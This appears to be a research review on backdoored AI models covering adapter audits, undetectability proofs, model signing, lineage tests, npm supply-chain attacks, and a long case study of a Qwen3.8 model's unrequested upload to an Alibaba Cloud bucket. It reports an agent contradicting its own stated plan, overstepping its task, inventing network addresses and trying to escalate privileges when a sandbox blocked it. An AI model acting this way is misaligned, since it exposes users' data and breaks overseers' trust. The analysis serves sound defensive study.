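In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five statistics about the change it makes to each of four kinds of attention matrix, such as whether a few directions dominate that change. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly labelled every new adapter as backdoored or clean in tests across three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using even simpler measures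 of the size of the change.

These classifiers have to learn from examples what a poisoned adapter looks like. According to Khilar, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a different way might produce an adapter unlike any of those examples.

Performance also seems to drop in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC of an adapter audit fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion, and the threshold that worked for one size didn't work for the other. At an AUROC of 65%, an audit would miss many bad adapters or reject many good ones. The final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, also found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". A clean adapter audit also wouldn't show whether the base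 model the adapter attaches to is safe.

### What the undetectability theorems cover

No method can find every possible backdoor if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

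Their most general theorem applies to any classifier. It shows that if an inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The theorem does not cover an inspector who can read the weights.

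They also proved a result that holds even when the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model, those that learn from random Fourier features (fixed random transformations of the input) and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

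Later work covers more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose owners have scrambled them to hide how they work. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than chance, by a bounded amount, at telling certain backdoored deep networks from clean ones. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical.

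| Theorem | Models covered | What the inspector can see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), queries only | Any classifier | Outputs for chosen inputs | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), full access | Random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice and statistical problems are hard to solve |
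| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Weights and architecture | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer, limits on how much later layers stretch or shrink differences, and whole-number inputs | The full model | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from exploiting it |

None of these theorems covers an ordinary open-weight coding model that an inspector can examine in full. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their approach to language models, but under a further assumption about hiding messages in normal-looking data. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that constructions of this kind are far from practical, and that even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits. They also report Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's observation that, in one of the 2022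 full-access constructions, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it.

The theorems also assume the attacker controls more than the training examples, for instance by choosing the random numbers or building the weights directly. Most backdoors in published experiments on language models come from poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies only on the labels of such examples can't get the same protection.

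Kaneko argues that if training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and learn to recognise it too. A trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

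This is of limited help to a developer, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, which a developer usually doesn't have. A base model's maker could also plant the backdoor by changing the weights directly instead of poisoning labels, and Kaneko's proof wouldn't cover that case.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that no one can detect may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

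They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

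Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in machine learning models, even undetectable ones. The proofs apply only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No one has shown that the right next step in a programming session follows such a pattern, so the proofs don't yet provide a way to neutralise backdoors in a coding agent.

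The 2022 paper covers two simpler remedies. Adding random noise to the input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will alter the input, but an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it. A few more rounds of training may not help, because an attacker can make the signature-based backdoor persist through them.

Restricting which addresses an agent can contact also works without detecting the hidden behaviour, but the behaviour stays in the weights and could still leak data through a service the developer has approved.

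## What provenance records can establish

Provenance records describe where a model, its data and its later changes came from, whereas testing and inspection examine the model as it is now. A developer who asks for a model's provenance may want to know four different things, and no single record covers them all.

| Question | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the files the publisher released? | A cryptographic signature | The publisher, or someone using its account, may have released a harmful model |
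| Which model do they descend from? | The developer's own statement, or a test of the weights or outputs | The statement may be missing or false, and the test may miss a relationship |
| What data and training produced them? | A build record, a bill of materials or the training data itself | The record may leave something out |
| Was any of it malicious? | No provenance record; only tests, inspection and review of the data | A rare trigger can escape all three |

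### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines two standard tools, a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The publisher creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

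1. The publisher computes a hash *hᵢ* = H(*fᵢ*) for each of the model's files, including the weights and configuration.
2. It lists all the files and their hashes in a manifest *m*.
3. It computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and releases *m* and *s* with the model.
4. The user checks *s* against *m* with the public key, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the manifest.

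If someone changes a single weight, that file's hash no longer matches. If they also change the manifest to fit, the signature fails.

The user still has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can upload an altered model under a familiar name and sign it with their own key, and the signature will be valid. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, says several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, and security researchers run others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model.

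A signature also covers only what the files contained when the publisher signed them. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a saved checkpoint. A signature on the finished model would not have revealed the tampering, because the damage was done before signing. Signing each checkpoint as it was saved could have exposed the change, unless the saboteur could also sign checkpoints.

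Adoption of model signing is still uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac says that the model-sharing site Kaggle has been adding signatures at upload and checking them on its servers. He says that model hubs, training frameworks and tools that download models automatically still need to adopt signing more widely. Until they do, many users will be protected only if they check signatures themselves. A developer whose supplier doesn't sign its models can at least record hashes of the files it tested and use them to detect whether someone later swapped the weights on the developer's own servers.

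### Bills of materials and build records

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The AI version described in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub proposal by ralphbean, also lists the training datasets and the base model. A separate build record describes how the developer made the model. Both are statements by the developer. Signing them proves who made them and that nobody has altered them since, but they could still be false. Even a true statement could be unhelpful, since one line may stand for a dataset of several hundred million documents.

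Provenance records are most useful after someone finds a problem. OpenSSF wants every dataset and model used in training to carry a signed statement of what went into it. Software could then read the statements, generate the bill of materials and list every model that used a dataset now known to be bad.

The current signature format holds only one statement per file, so a model with a long history would need dozens of files. OpenSSF is working on a way to hold all the statements in a single file. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line, so the format would have to reveal omissions as well as changes.

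Governments have begun to ask for some provenance records. In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to track where their AI data come from, verify the data with hashes and sign trusted revisions. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary could show that a model was trained on public code, but it would be far too coarse to reveal a few hundred poisoned files.

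### Finding a model's relatives

If researchers found a credential-stealing backdoor in a popular base model, everyone who had built on that model would need to test for the trigger, since fine-tuning may not have removed the backdoor. For Alibaba's Qwen family, that could mean checking well over 100,000 public derivatives. But a company that bought a finished model, or downloaded one from an intermediary, might not know that its model needs testing.

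Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model but does not require them to or check what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study that found more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. Researchers have therefore developed ways to test whether two models are related without relying on the uploader.

Some of these tests compare weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so two related models stay close together. If *a* and *b* are lists of weights sampled from the same positions in two models, their similarity is

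cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

On one similarity measure, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Bin Adil and Aamir combine this measure with three others in a tool that downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. The tool names no parent when the evidence is ambiguous, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

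Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, put an exact probability on the result. The units inside a layer can change places, along with their connections, without affecting what the model does. Their order is therefore an accident of the random weights the model started from. If two models started independently, shuffling the units of one should not make the pair any less similar. After *T* random shuffles, the p-value is

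*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, *p* is 0.001, which is strong evidence that the models are related. A shortcut gives much smaller *p*-values without so many shuffles.

Other tests need only a model's outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its proposed parent the same short random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. They infer a relationship if the suspect's tokens match the parent's significantly more often than they match those of a set of other models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rely on the tendency of models to memorize recent training examples better than early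 ones. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to examples from late in a base model's training than to earlier ones, it probably descends from that base.

Distillation needs a different test, because a student may share no weights with its teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues replace the words in a model's answers with their parts of speech, then look for sentence patterns characteristic of one candidate teacher (*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, 2026).

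| Study | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | Right parent for 13 of 13 models; no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues | All the weights, with both models built to the same design | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 short prompts | 90% to 95% of reported matches correct; 80% to 90% of real ones found |
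| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's probabilities and the base model's training data in order | *p* of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models |
| Jang and colleagues | Text from the suspect and the candidate teachers | Right teacher for 12 of 12 models |

The weight tests work well when nobody is trying to disguise a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues correctly matched one model to its base even after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the amount used to train the base. Continued pretraining, which Cursor also used for Composer 2, therefore doesn't necessarily hide a model's origin.

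A large structural change can hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match for a model whose maker had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, one of two awkward cases they left out of their main score. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can also defeat three of the tool's four measures. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands such rearrangement but, unlike their first, does not give exact probabilities.

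A similarity score is also hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group used the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which compares how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later found in *Who Built This Model?* that scores from this kind of comparison for independently trained models overlapped substantially with those for models of different sizes in the same series. The Pangu result therefore justified further investigation but was not enough to settle the dispute.

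Output tests can also mistake similar training data for shared ancestry. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. The test by Nikolić and colleagues became less precise with more prompts because it began to pick up these similarities. Its results also depend heavily on the comparison models. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the matches it reported were correct on the more varied of two benchmarks.

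Even at its best, that test would miss 10% to 20% of a defective model's descendants. A company could reasonably use it to list models to check, but a model's absence from the list wouldn't rule out the defect.

The perfect score for distillation comes from only 12 models, all descended from two small students of the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Two of the 12 were later trained on more of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Jang and colleagues stress that a verdict of "no match" means only that the current text doesn't point to any candidate. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was almost always right when a model had a single teacher, but it needs a copy of the student from before distillation. When Jang and colleagues gave it a copy from after distillation, it identified the teacher for only 3 of the 12 models on mathematics prompts.

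### The Miasma attacks

Ordinary software has had signed build records for longer than AI models, and attacks in 2026 showed how those records can fail. On 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Installing one released a worm called Miasma, which stole credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services.

Microsoft (2026), which investigated the attack, reported that the packages "carried authentic provenance signatures". The attackers had taken over the project's automated publishing process, which signed the packages as usual.

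According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the break-in began with an infected code editor extension, which gave the attackers control of a GitHub account. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they then used the account to add a fake release procedure to short-lived side branches of the project, and that npm accepted the packages it produced. The protections on the main branch did not apply. Red Hat found that none of its products had included the packages.

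Three weeks earlier, a related attack had placed 84 malicious packages on npm under the name of another project, TanStack. SLSA (2026), the project that defines the widely used format for these build records, explains that the attacker stole a temporary signing credential from the build machine's memory. The records correctly named the project, the build service and the release procedure, but TanStack's maintainers had never meant to publish the packages.

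SLSA argues that a build service meeting its higher standard, which isolates each build from the others, would have stopped the TanStack attack. Isolation probably would not have stopped the Red Hat attack, because the attackers could rewrite the release procedure. But provenance records normally name the branch a package was built from. A user who accepted only packages from the main branch should therefore have been able to reject the Red Hat packages, though that check would have accepted the TanStack ones.

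An attacker who took over a model maker's release process could give altered weights a valid signature, and a maker that had deliberately trained in a backdoor could simply sign the model itself. A signature identifies the source of a model, which helps to stop impostors and establish responsibility later, but it does not guarantee how the model behaves.

Miasma also shows that a theft from a programmer's machine may have nothing to do with the model. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a later wave added configuration files to software projects so that coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, would run the worm when a developer opened the project. An investigator who knew only that credentials were stolen during an agent's session could easily mistakenly blame the model's weights.

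### What fuller disclosure would add

If a model's maker published its training data, outsiders could search the data for a suspected trigger and see what followed it. They could also use the exact lineage test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which requires knowing the order of the training examples. When researchers found a poisoned public dataset, developers could check whether their base model had been trained on it.

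Reviewers can sample a collection that is too large to read in full, but the sample size they need depends on how common the poisoned documents are. Suppose a collection holds 500 million documents and 0.1% of them are poisoned, the share Hu and colleagues used in their pretraining experiment. A random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, though a reviewer might not recognise it. If only 250 of the 500 million documents were poisoned, the sample would have to contain about 6 million for the same chance.

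The objection is right about reading the data from start to finish, but weaker against targeted searches. Finding every file that mentions an unknown server takes much less compute than training a model, and only one group has to find the problem for everyone else to benefit. Searchers need to know what to look for, so disclosure would probably help most after a suspicious event.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the published data are complete. The training-order test could show that a model had learned from the published examples in the stated order. But if the maker had also added a few hundred more examples, or edited the weights directly afterwards, the test would give almost the same result.

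Independent developers can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare the result with the released version. SLSA recommends this as a check for a compromised build process. Few organisations could afford to retrain a trillion-parameter model for such a comparison, and small differences in hardware and software would probably prevent an exact match.

Smaller steps are much easier to check. A developer who downloads a compressed copy of a model can compress the original with the same software and settings, then compare the two compressed copies. For a merged model, which averages the weights of several others, a developer can estimate the proportions used. Bin Adil and Aamir did this from samples of the weights of one model, recovering 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 where its maker had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. These checks can expose an intermediary that changed more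 than it admitted, but not a backdoor in the original models.

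## The Qwen3.8 upload attempt: planted backdoor or training artefact?

On 26 October 2026, Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's open-weight models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test, without being asked to upload anything. Several groups have since tested the model and its close relatives. Their results fit a training artefact better than a planted backdoor, but they can't rule out a backdoor, because only Alibaba has the records that would show where the behaviour came from.

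### What Cohere reported

Alibaba had released the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in August to preview the design of its next generation, Qwen4. By late October, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026).

Cohere was running the model through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting a common attack in which someone downloads a script with the command-line tool curl and then runs it. Instead, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named storage area that a customer rents) in Alibaba Cloud's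 Beijing region, and checked whether the upload had worked.

Just before this, the model wrote in its reasoning that a brief acknowledgement was enough and that it would make no tool call. It also referred to an earlier exchange with the user that never took place. Cohere finds such invented exchanges in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first replies, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), but hasn't been able to connect them to the upload.

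Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, so the upload failed. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. One re-run is weak evidence, since a behaviour that appeared in half of all runs would be missing from it half the time.

The estimated rate, fewer than one in 100,000 calls, is more informative but still rough. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) repeats Cohere's calculation that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. Cohere has published only one trace (a full record of what the model wrote and ran). If that was the only upload attempt it saw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one-fortieth to more than five times the observed rate.

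Alibaba gave no explanation at the time. Reuters couldn't reach the company outside business hours on the day of the announcement, and Cornelißen wrote the next day that Alibaba had not commented or answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register.

Cohere competes with Alibaba for business and government customers, and in the same post it called on governments to set conditions on where models come from, which would probably hurt its Chinese competitors. Cohere also published the trace, the exact tokens and a script for repeating part of the experiment, so outsiders can examine the evidence for its interpretation.

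Cohere's co-founders have described the finding differently. Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". That was a broad claim to base on one published trace, although later tests partly support it. Ivan Zhang told The Register that Cohere had no evidence of a deliberate act and was not alleging one.

### Was the model testing its rule?

Some security practitioners saw nothing strange in the trace, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026). The assignment was about curl, and the model ran a curl command. People who write detection rules often perform a harmless version of the suspicious activity and base the rule on what it leaves in the logs.

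This explanation is reasonable for the first three steps, because an analyst preparing such a test would want to know what was in the folder, which tools were installed and whether the network worked. It explains the upload less well. As Franzen points out, the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by running the downloaded file, and the model did neither. An upload to outside storage would have left different log entries. The upload may have been a poor attempt to test the rule, but the model had just written that it would use no tools.

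### Tests that begin in the middle of a command

To find out what led to the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and let it write the rest (prefilling). Constantin reports that Cohere did this hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of those hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

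Cohere interprets the first result as an attempt to take credentials, which seems too strong. The key-server address appears in many tutorials and security write-ups, so a model forced to finish a network command may write it because it is familiar. The blog int8 forced four other models to complete a web address 100,000 times each. Of those completions, 226 contained the same key-server address, but only four of the 226 were requests for credentials.

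Prefilling also can't measure how often the model starts an upload by itself. The probability that a model uploads something to a host *h* during a fresh task is

P(upload to *h*) = P(model starts an upload) × P(*h* | upload started)

If the experimenter writes the first half of the upload command, the experiment measures only how often the model chooses a particular host, not how often it starts an upload. Suppose two models each choose that host in 5% of the uploads they start. A model that starts an upload in one of every ten tasks will upload to that host in one task in 200. A model that starts one in every million tasks will do so in one task in 20 million. A prefilled test would give 5% for both models.

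Check Point's 64 replays are limited because each began after the test string, when the model had only the destination left to write, as Wes explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). The replays produced 52 different host names, some of them local-looking or invalid.

No single host can therefore account for more than 13 of the 64 replays. That counts against a backdoor built to deliver data to one collection point. By comparison, the JFrog researchers' backdoored model wrote exactly the same command in all 42 trials in which it attacked. However, different host names can belong to the same cloud provider, so the replays don't rule out a preference for Alibaba Cloud.

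Check Point also began some replays earlier, when the model was checking which transfer tools the machine had. Listing the same two tools in the opposite order changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. This sensitivity to an irrelevant detail suggests the model was continuing a familiar pattern. But these replays still began inside a tool call, as Check Point acknowledges, so they don't measure how often the model would start one.

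Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, ran a much larger prefilling test of 93,000 completions under varied prompts. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family, wrote the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions, or 0.8%. Two older Qwen3.6 models never did. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so something relevant changed between the two generations. Either a new training environment or a planted behaviour could have produced it.

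Cohere's published tokens allow a more direct measurement. Someone with the weights could feed the model the task and the recorded reasoning, stop just before the first tool call, and calculate the probability that the model starts one. This would take a single pass through the model instead of hundreds of thousands of runs. The result would apply only to that piece of reasoning, but repeating the calculation over many newly generated pieces would give an estimate for the task. That estimate would cover tool calls of any kind, so the later steps leading to the upload would need the same calculation.

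### Tests that begin with a fresh task

Three groups looked at what Qwen3.8 models do when nobody writes part of a command for them. The table lists their work alongside the prefilled tests.

| Group | Starting point | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Inside the upload command, just before the destination | 64 replays | 52 different host names |
| Zenity | Inside a network command | 93,000 completions from three models | Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 from Qwen3.8-27B, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models |
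| Vals AI | Ordinary evaluation tasks | Its existing evaluation traces | Requests through an Alibaba Cloud address from three Qwen3.8 models, and none from Qwen3.7 models |
| sai.science | Fresh tasks in a sandbox | 170 runs | No uploads; invented addresses in 5 of 20 Flash-Next runs and 3 of 20 runs of Qwen3.8-27B |
| Forum AI | A request for a web page, which the sandbox refused | 512 runs of Qwen3.8-27B | 74 runs tried an Alibaba Cloud address |

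Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched its existing traces for the Alibaba domain. The three Qwen3.8 models had tried to fetch web pages through addresses that appeared nowhere in their tasks. Some of these invented addresses contained dates from a period when the models may have been going through RL. Le Recul reports that Vals AI found no evidence that the models were maliciously contacting China or trying to extract sensitive data.

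People running Qwen3.8 models as agents had been noticing similar requests since mid-September, more than a month before Cohere's post. A developer who wrote a tool to block them examined 187 such requests and found that none of the destination hosts had appeared earlier in the conversation. Prompt injection is therefore an unlikely explanation for those requests, because an injected instruction would normally have to name the destination in text the model had read.

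Vals AI found download requests, whereas Cohere saw an upload. The two are probably related, since both involve Qwen3.8 models contacting Alibaba storage that nobody had mentioned, but the evidence for downloads is far stronger. In the sai.science rerun, for which the record of every run is public, invented addresses were common, but only a few pointed to the Alibaba host, and there were no uploads.

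The absence of uploads doesn't contradict Cohere. Even if every one of the 170 runs had included 50 calls, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls would have had only about an 8% chance of appearing. But because the runs produced no uploads, Cohere's trace is still the only evidence of the uncued upload that started the dispute.

### What happens inside Qwen3.8-27B

Forum AI found it could reliably trigger the download requests by blocking the network and having the sandbox return a fake "access forbidden" message when the model requested a web page. In 74 of 512 runs (14.5%), the model then tried to get the page through an Alibaba Cloud address.

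The model's reasoning did not mention Alibaba or the storage bucket in any of the 74 runs. The Alibaba address appeared only in the tool call. The reasoning included a plan to look for a cached copy of the page in about 30 runs, to use a mirror (a copy on another site) in about 30, and to go through a proxy in ten.

Forum AI then identified neurons involved in the behaviour and switched them off at different moments. This made no clear difference while the model was reasoning (17 requests in 128 runs against 14), but stopped all requests when done while the model was writing the address. The model apparently makes a general plan to find the page some other way, and comes up with the Alibaba address only when it has to write a specific one.

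This explains how the model's reasoning and action could differ without the model concealing anything, but it doesn't distinguish an artefact from a backdoor. Researchers have trained backdoored agents to make hidden calls without mentioning them, and the address in such a call could also come from neurons that matter only when the model writes it.

The contents of the requests are more informative. All 74 addresses followed one template, the kind cloud storage services use for temporary links, and none contained any part of the address of the page the model was trying to fetch. A proxy needs that address, so the requests would have been useless for fetching the page. They would have been almost as useless for stealing data, because they would have given the recipient only the machine's internet address and the time.

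In the same 512 runs, the model sent the full address of the page it was reading to an unrelated public page-fetching service 47 times. In 42 of those cases, it first named the service in its reasoning. If a company's agents read confidential pages, these undisguised and apparently helpful requests could reveal more than the request that caused the alarm.

Removing the behaviour took three rounds of patching. The first patch to the relevant neurons stopped one form of the request, but the model then produced the address in other forms, such as in a shell command instead of a call to the page-fetching tool. An artefact can evidently be as hard to remove cleanly as some backdoors planted in laboratory studies.

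None of these groups fine-tuned a Qwen3.8 model and then checked whether it still made the requests. That would be the most useful experiment for a developer building on one, and it would take little effort because Forum AI's test identifies what triggers the behaviour. At a rate of 14.5%, 20 runs have about a 95% chance of showing at least one request. A few hundred runs before and after fine-tuning would show whether the rate had dropped substantially.

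### Attempt, destination, transmission and intent

Wes separates four claims about the incident, and the evidence is far stronger for some than for others. Much of the public argument treated them as a single claim, either true or false.

There is good evidence that the model attempted an upload. Cohere published the trace, and Le Recul notes that the attempt came in a normal run and that Cohere used prefilling only afterwards, to look for the cause, so some critics were wrong to suggest that prefilling had produced it. However, there is only one trace, from one company, and Cornelißen notes that it stops before the result of the command. The download requests make the attempt easier to believe, because they show that Qwen3.8 models contact Alibaba storage without being asked.

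The destination was an address on Alibaba Cloud, which doesn't mean that Alibaba controlled it. Many developers on X compared the upload attempt to an American model trying to store a file on Amazon's cloud service, where anyone can rent space. When Franzen queried the address, the service returned a message that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed during Cohere's test three days earlier, and Cohere hasn't established who, if anyone, controlled it then.

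A missing bucket makes a working spying operation less likely, since there would have been nowhere to collect the data. But Le Recul warns that somebody else could take over an unused name, and then even requests that were a harmless leftover from training would go to a stranger. If the stranger's server replied, the reply would enter the agent's context and could carry injected instructions.

Cohere's sandbox blocked the request, so nothing was transmitted, and none of the follow-ups found a Qwen model that had sent anyone's secrets to Alibaba. The attempted upload contained only the fixed test string. Franzen notes that the model had not included the folder listing or the network settings it had just read. On a normal developer's machine, the request would have reached Alibaba Cloud's servers, even if they then rejected it because the bucket didn't exist.

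For intent there is no direct evidence either way, because a trace records only what a model did.

### The case for an artefact

The artefact explanation has a plausible mechanism. Companies train agents with RL in thousands of simulated working environments. As Сизов (2026) describes in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, if Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default, without anyone planning it.

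Cohere has seen its own models pick up odd habits in such environments. Zhang said that models sometimes become very creative in trying to get out of their sandboxes. Constantin describes another of Cohere's tests, in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did something similar. It tried to create a temporary disk in memory without having permission, and when the container blocked this, it tried to obtain administrator rights in a separate, isolated part of the system. This had nothing to do with Alibaba, and suggests that RL taught the model to get around obstacles.

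Some of the evidence on both sides hardly helps to choose between the explanations. In terms of probability, each observation *E* changes the odds as follows:

odds of a backdoor after *E* = odds before × P(*E* | backdoor) / P(*E* | artefact)

An Alibaba address is about equally likely under either explanation, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a company's engineers tend to use its own cloud for training and might also use it for spying. The AI developer Eugene Cheah made much the same point by asking whether a future Cohere model that referred to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

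Other observations do favour an artefact. A backdoor meant to steal data should usually name one destination where the attacker can collect the data, but Check Point's replays produced 52. It should also send something worth having, but the upload contained a test string and the download requests contained nothing from the task. If the model memorised links from its training environments, that would explain why the dates match a likely period of training, which is hard to explain as part of an attack. An attacker would also have little reason to build a backdoor that goes off in 14.5% of runs after an ordinary error message, because many people would notice it, as users did within weeks of the release.

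The int8 comparison shows how easily training data can produce this kind of result. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.5-9B completed web addresses with OpenAI's service about as often as with Alibaba Cloud, and nobody suspects OpenAI of planting that behaviour. GLM-4-9B, from a Chinese developer without its own cloud business, named Alibaba Cloud one-thirteenth as often as Qwen3.5-9B did. The two American models mostly wrote a standard placeholder address. These were all older or different models, so the comparison doesn't establish what happened in Qwen3.8.

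Several outside researchers reached the same view, most of them within a day or two of Cohere's post. Adam Karvonen of Truthful AI called the story overblown and guessed that the upload attempt was a training artefact. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers cited by TechCrunch also considered a training artefact more likely than espionage. The larger follow-ups came later and have mostly supported this view.

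### Reasons to remain suspicious

The main weakness of the artefact explanation is that its best evidence concerns the downloads, not the upload. If Qwen3.8 models picked up the download habit by accident, the upload may have the same origin, but nobody has shown that it does. The upload followed an inventory of the machine and wasn't a response to a blocked page. No follow-up has reproduced that sequence from a fresh task.

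The groups were also investigating a behaviour that had already appeared, so they had no reason to try other triggers. Their results make it less likely that this behaviour is an attack, but barely change the probability that the same weights contain some other hidden behaviour.

An attacker could also try to disguise a backdoor as an accident, for example by having it send requests that resemble leftovers from training. This explanation deserves some weight, but any clumsy behaviour could be called a disguise, so no test result would count against it. The disguise explanation is useful only when it predicts something the artefact explanation does not, for instance that the requests would start to contain real secrets under some condition. Researchers could test that by placing fake credentials within the model's reach and varying the task, the company names and the language.

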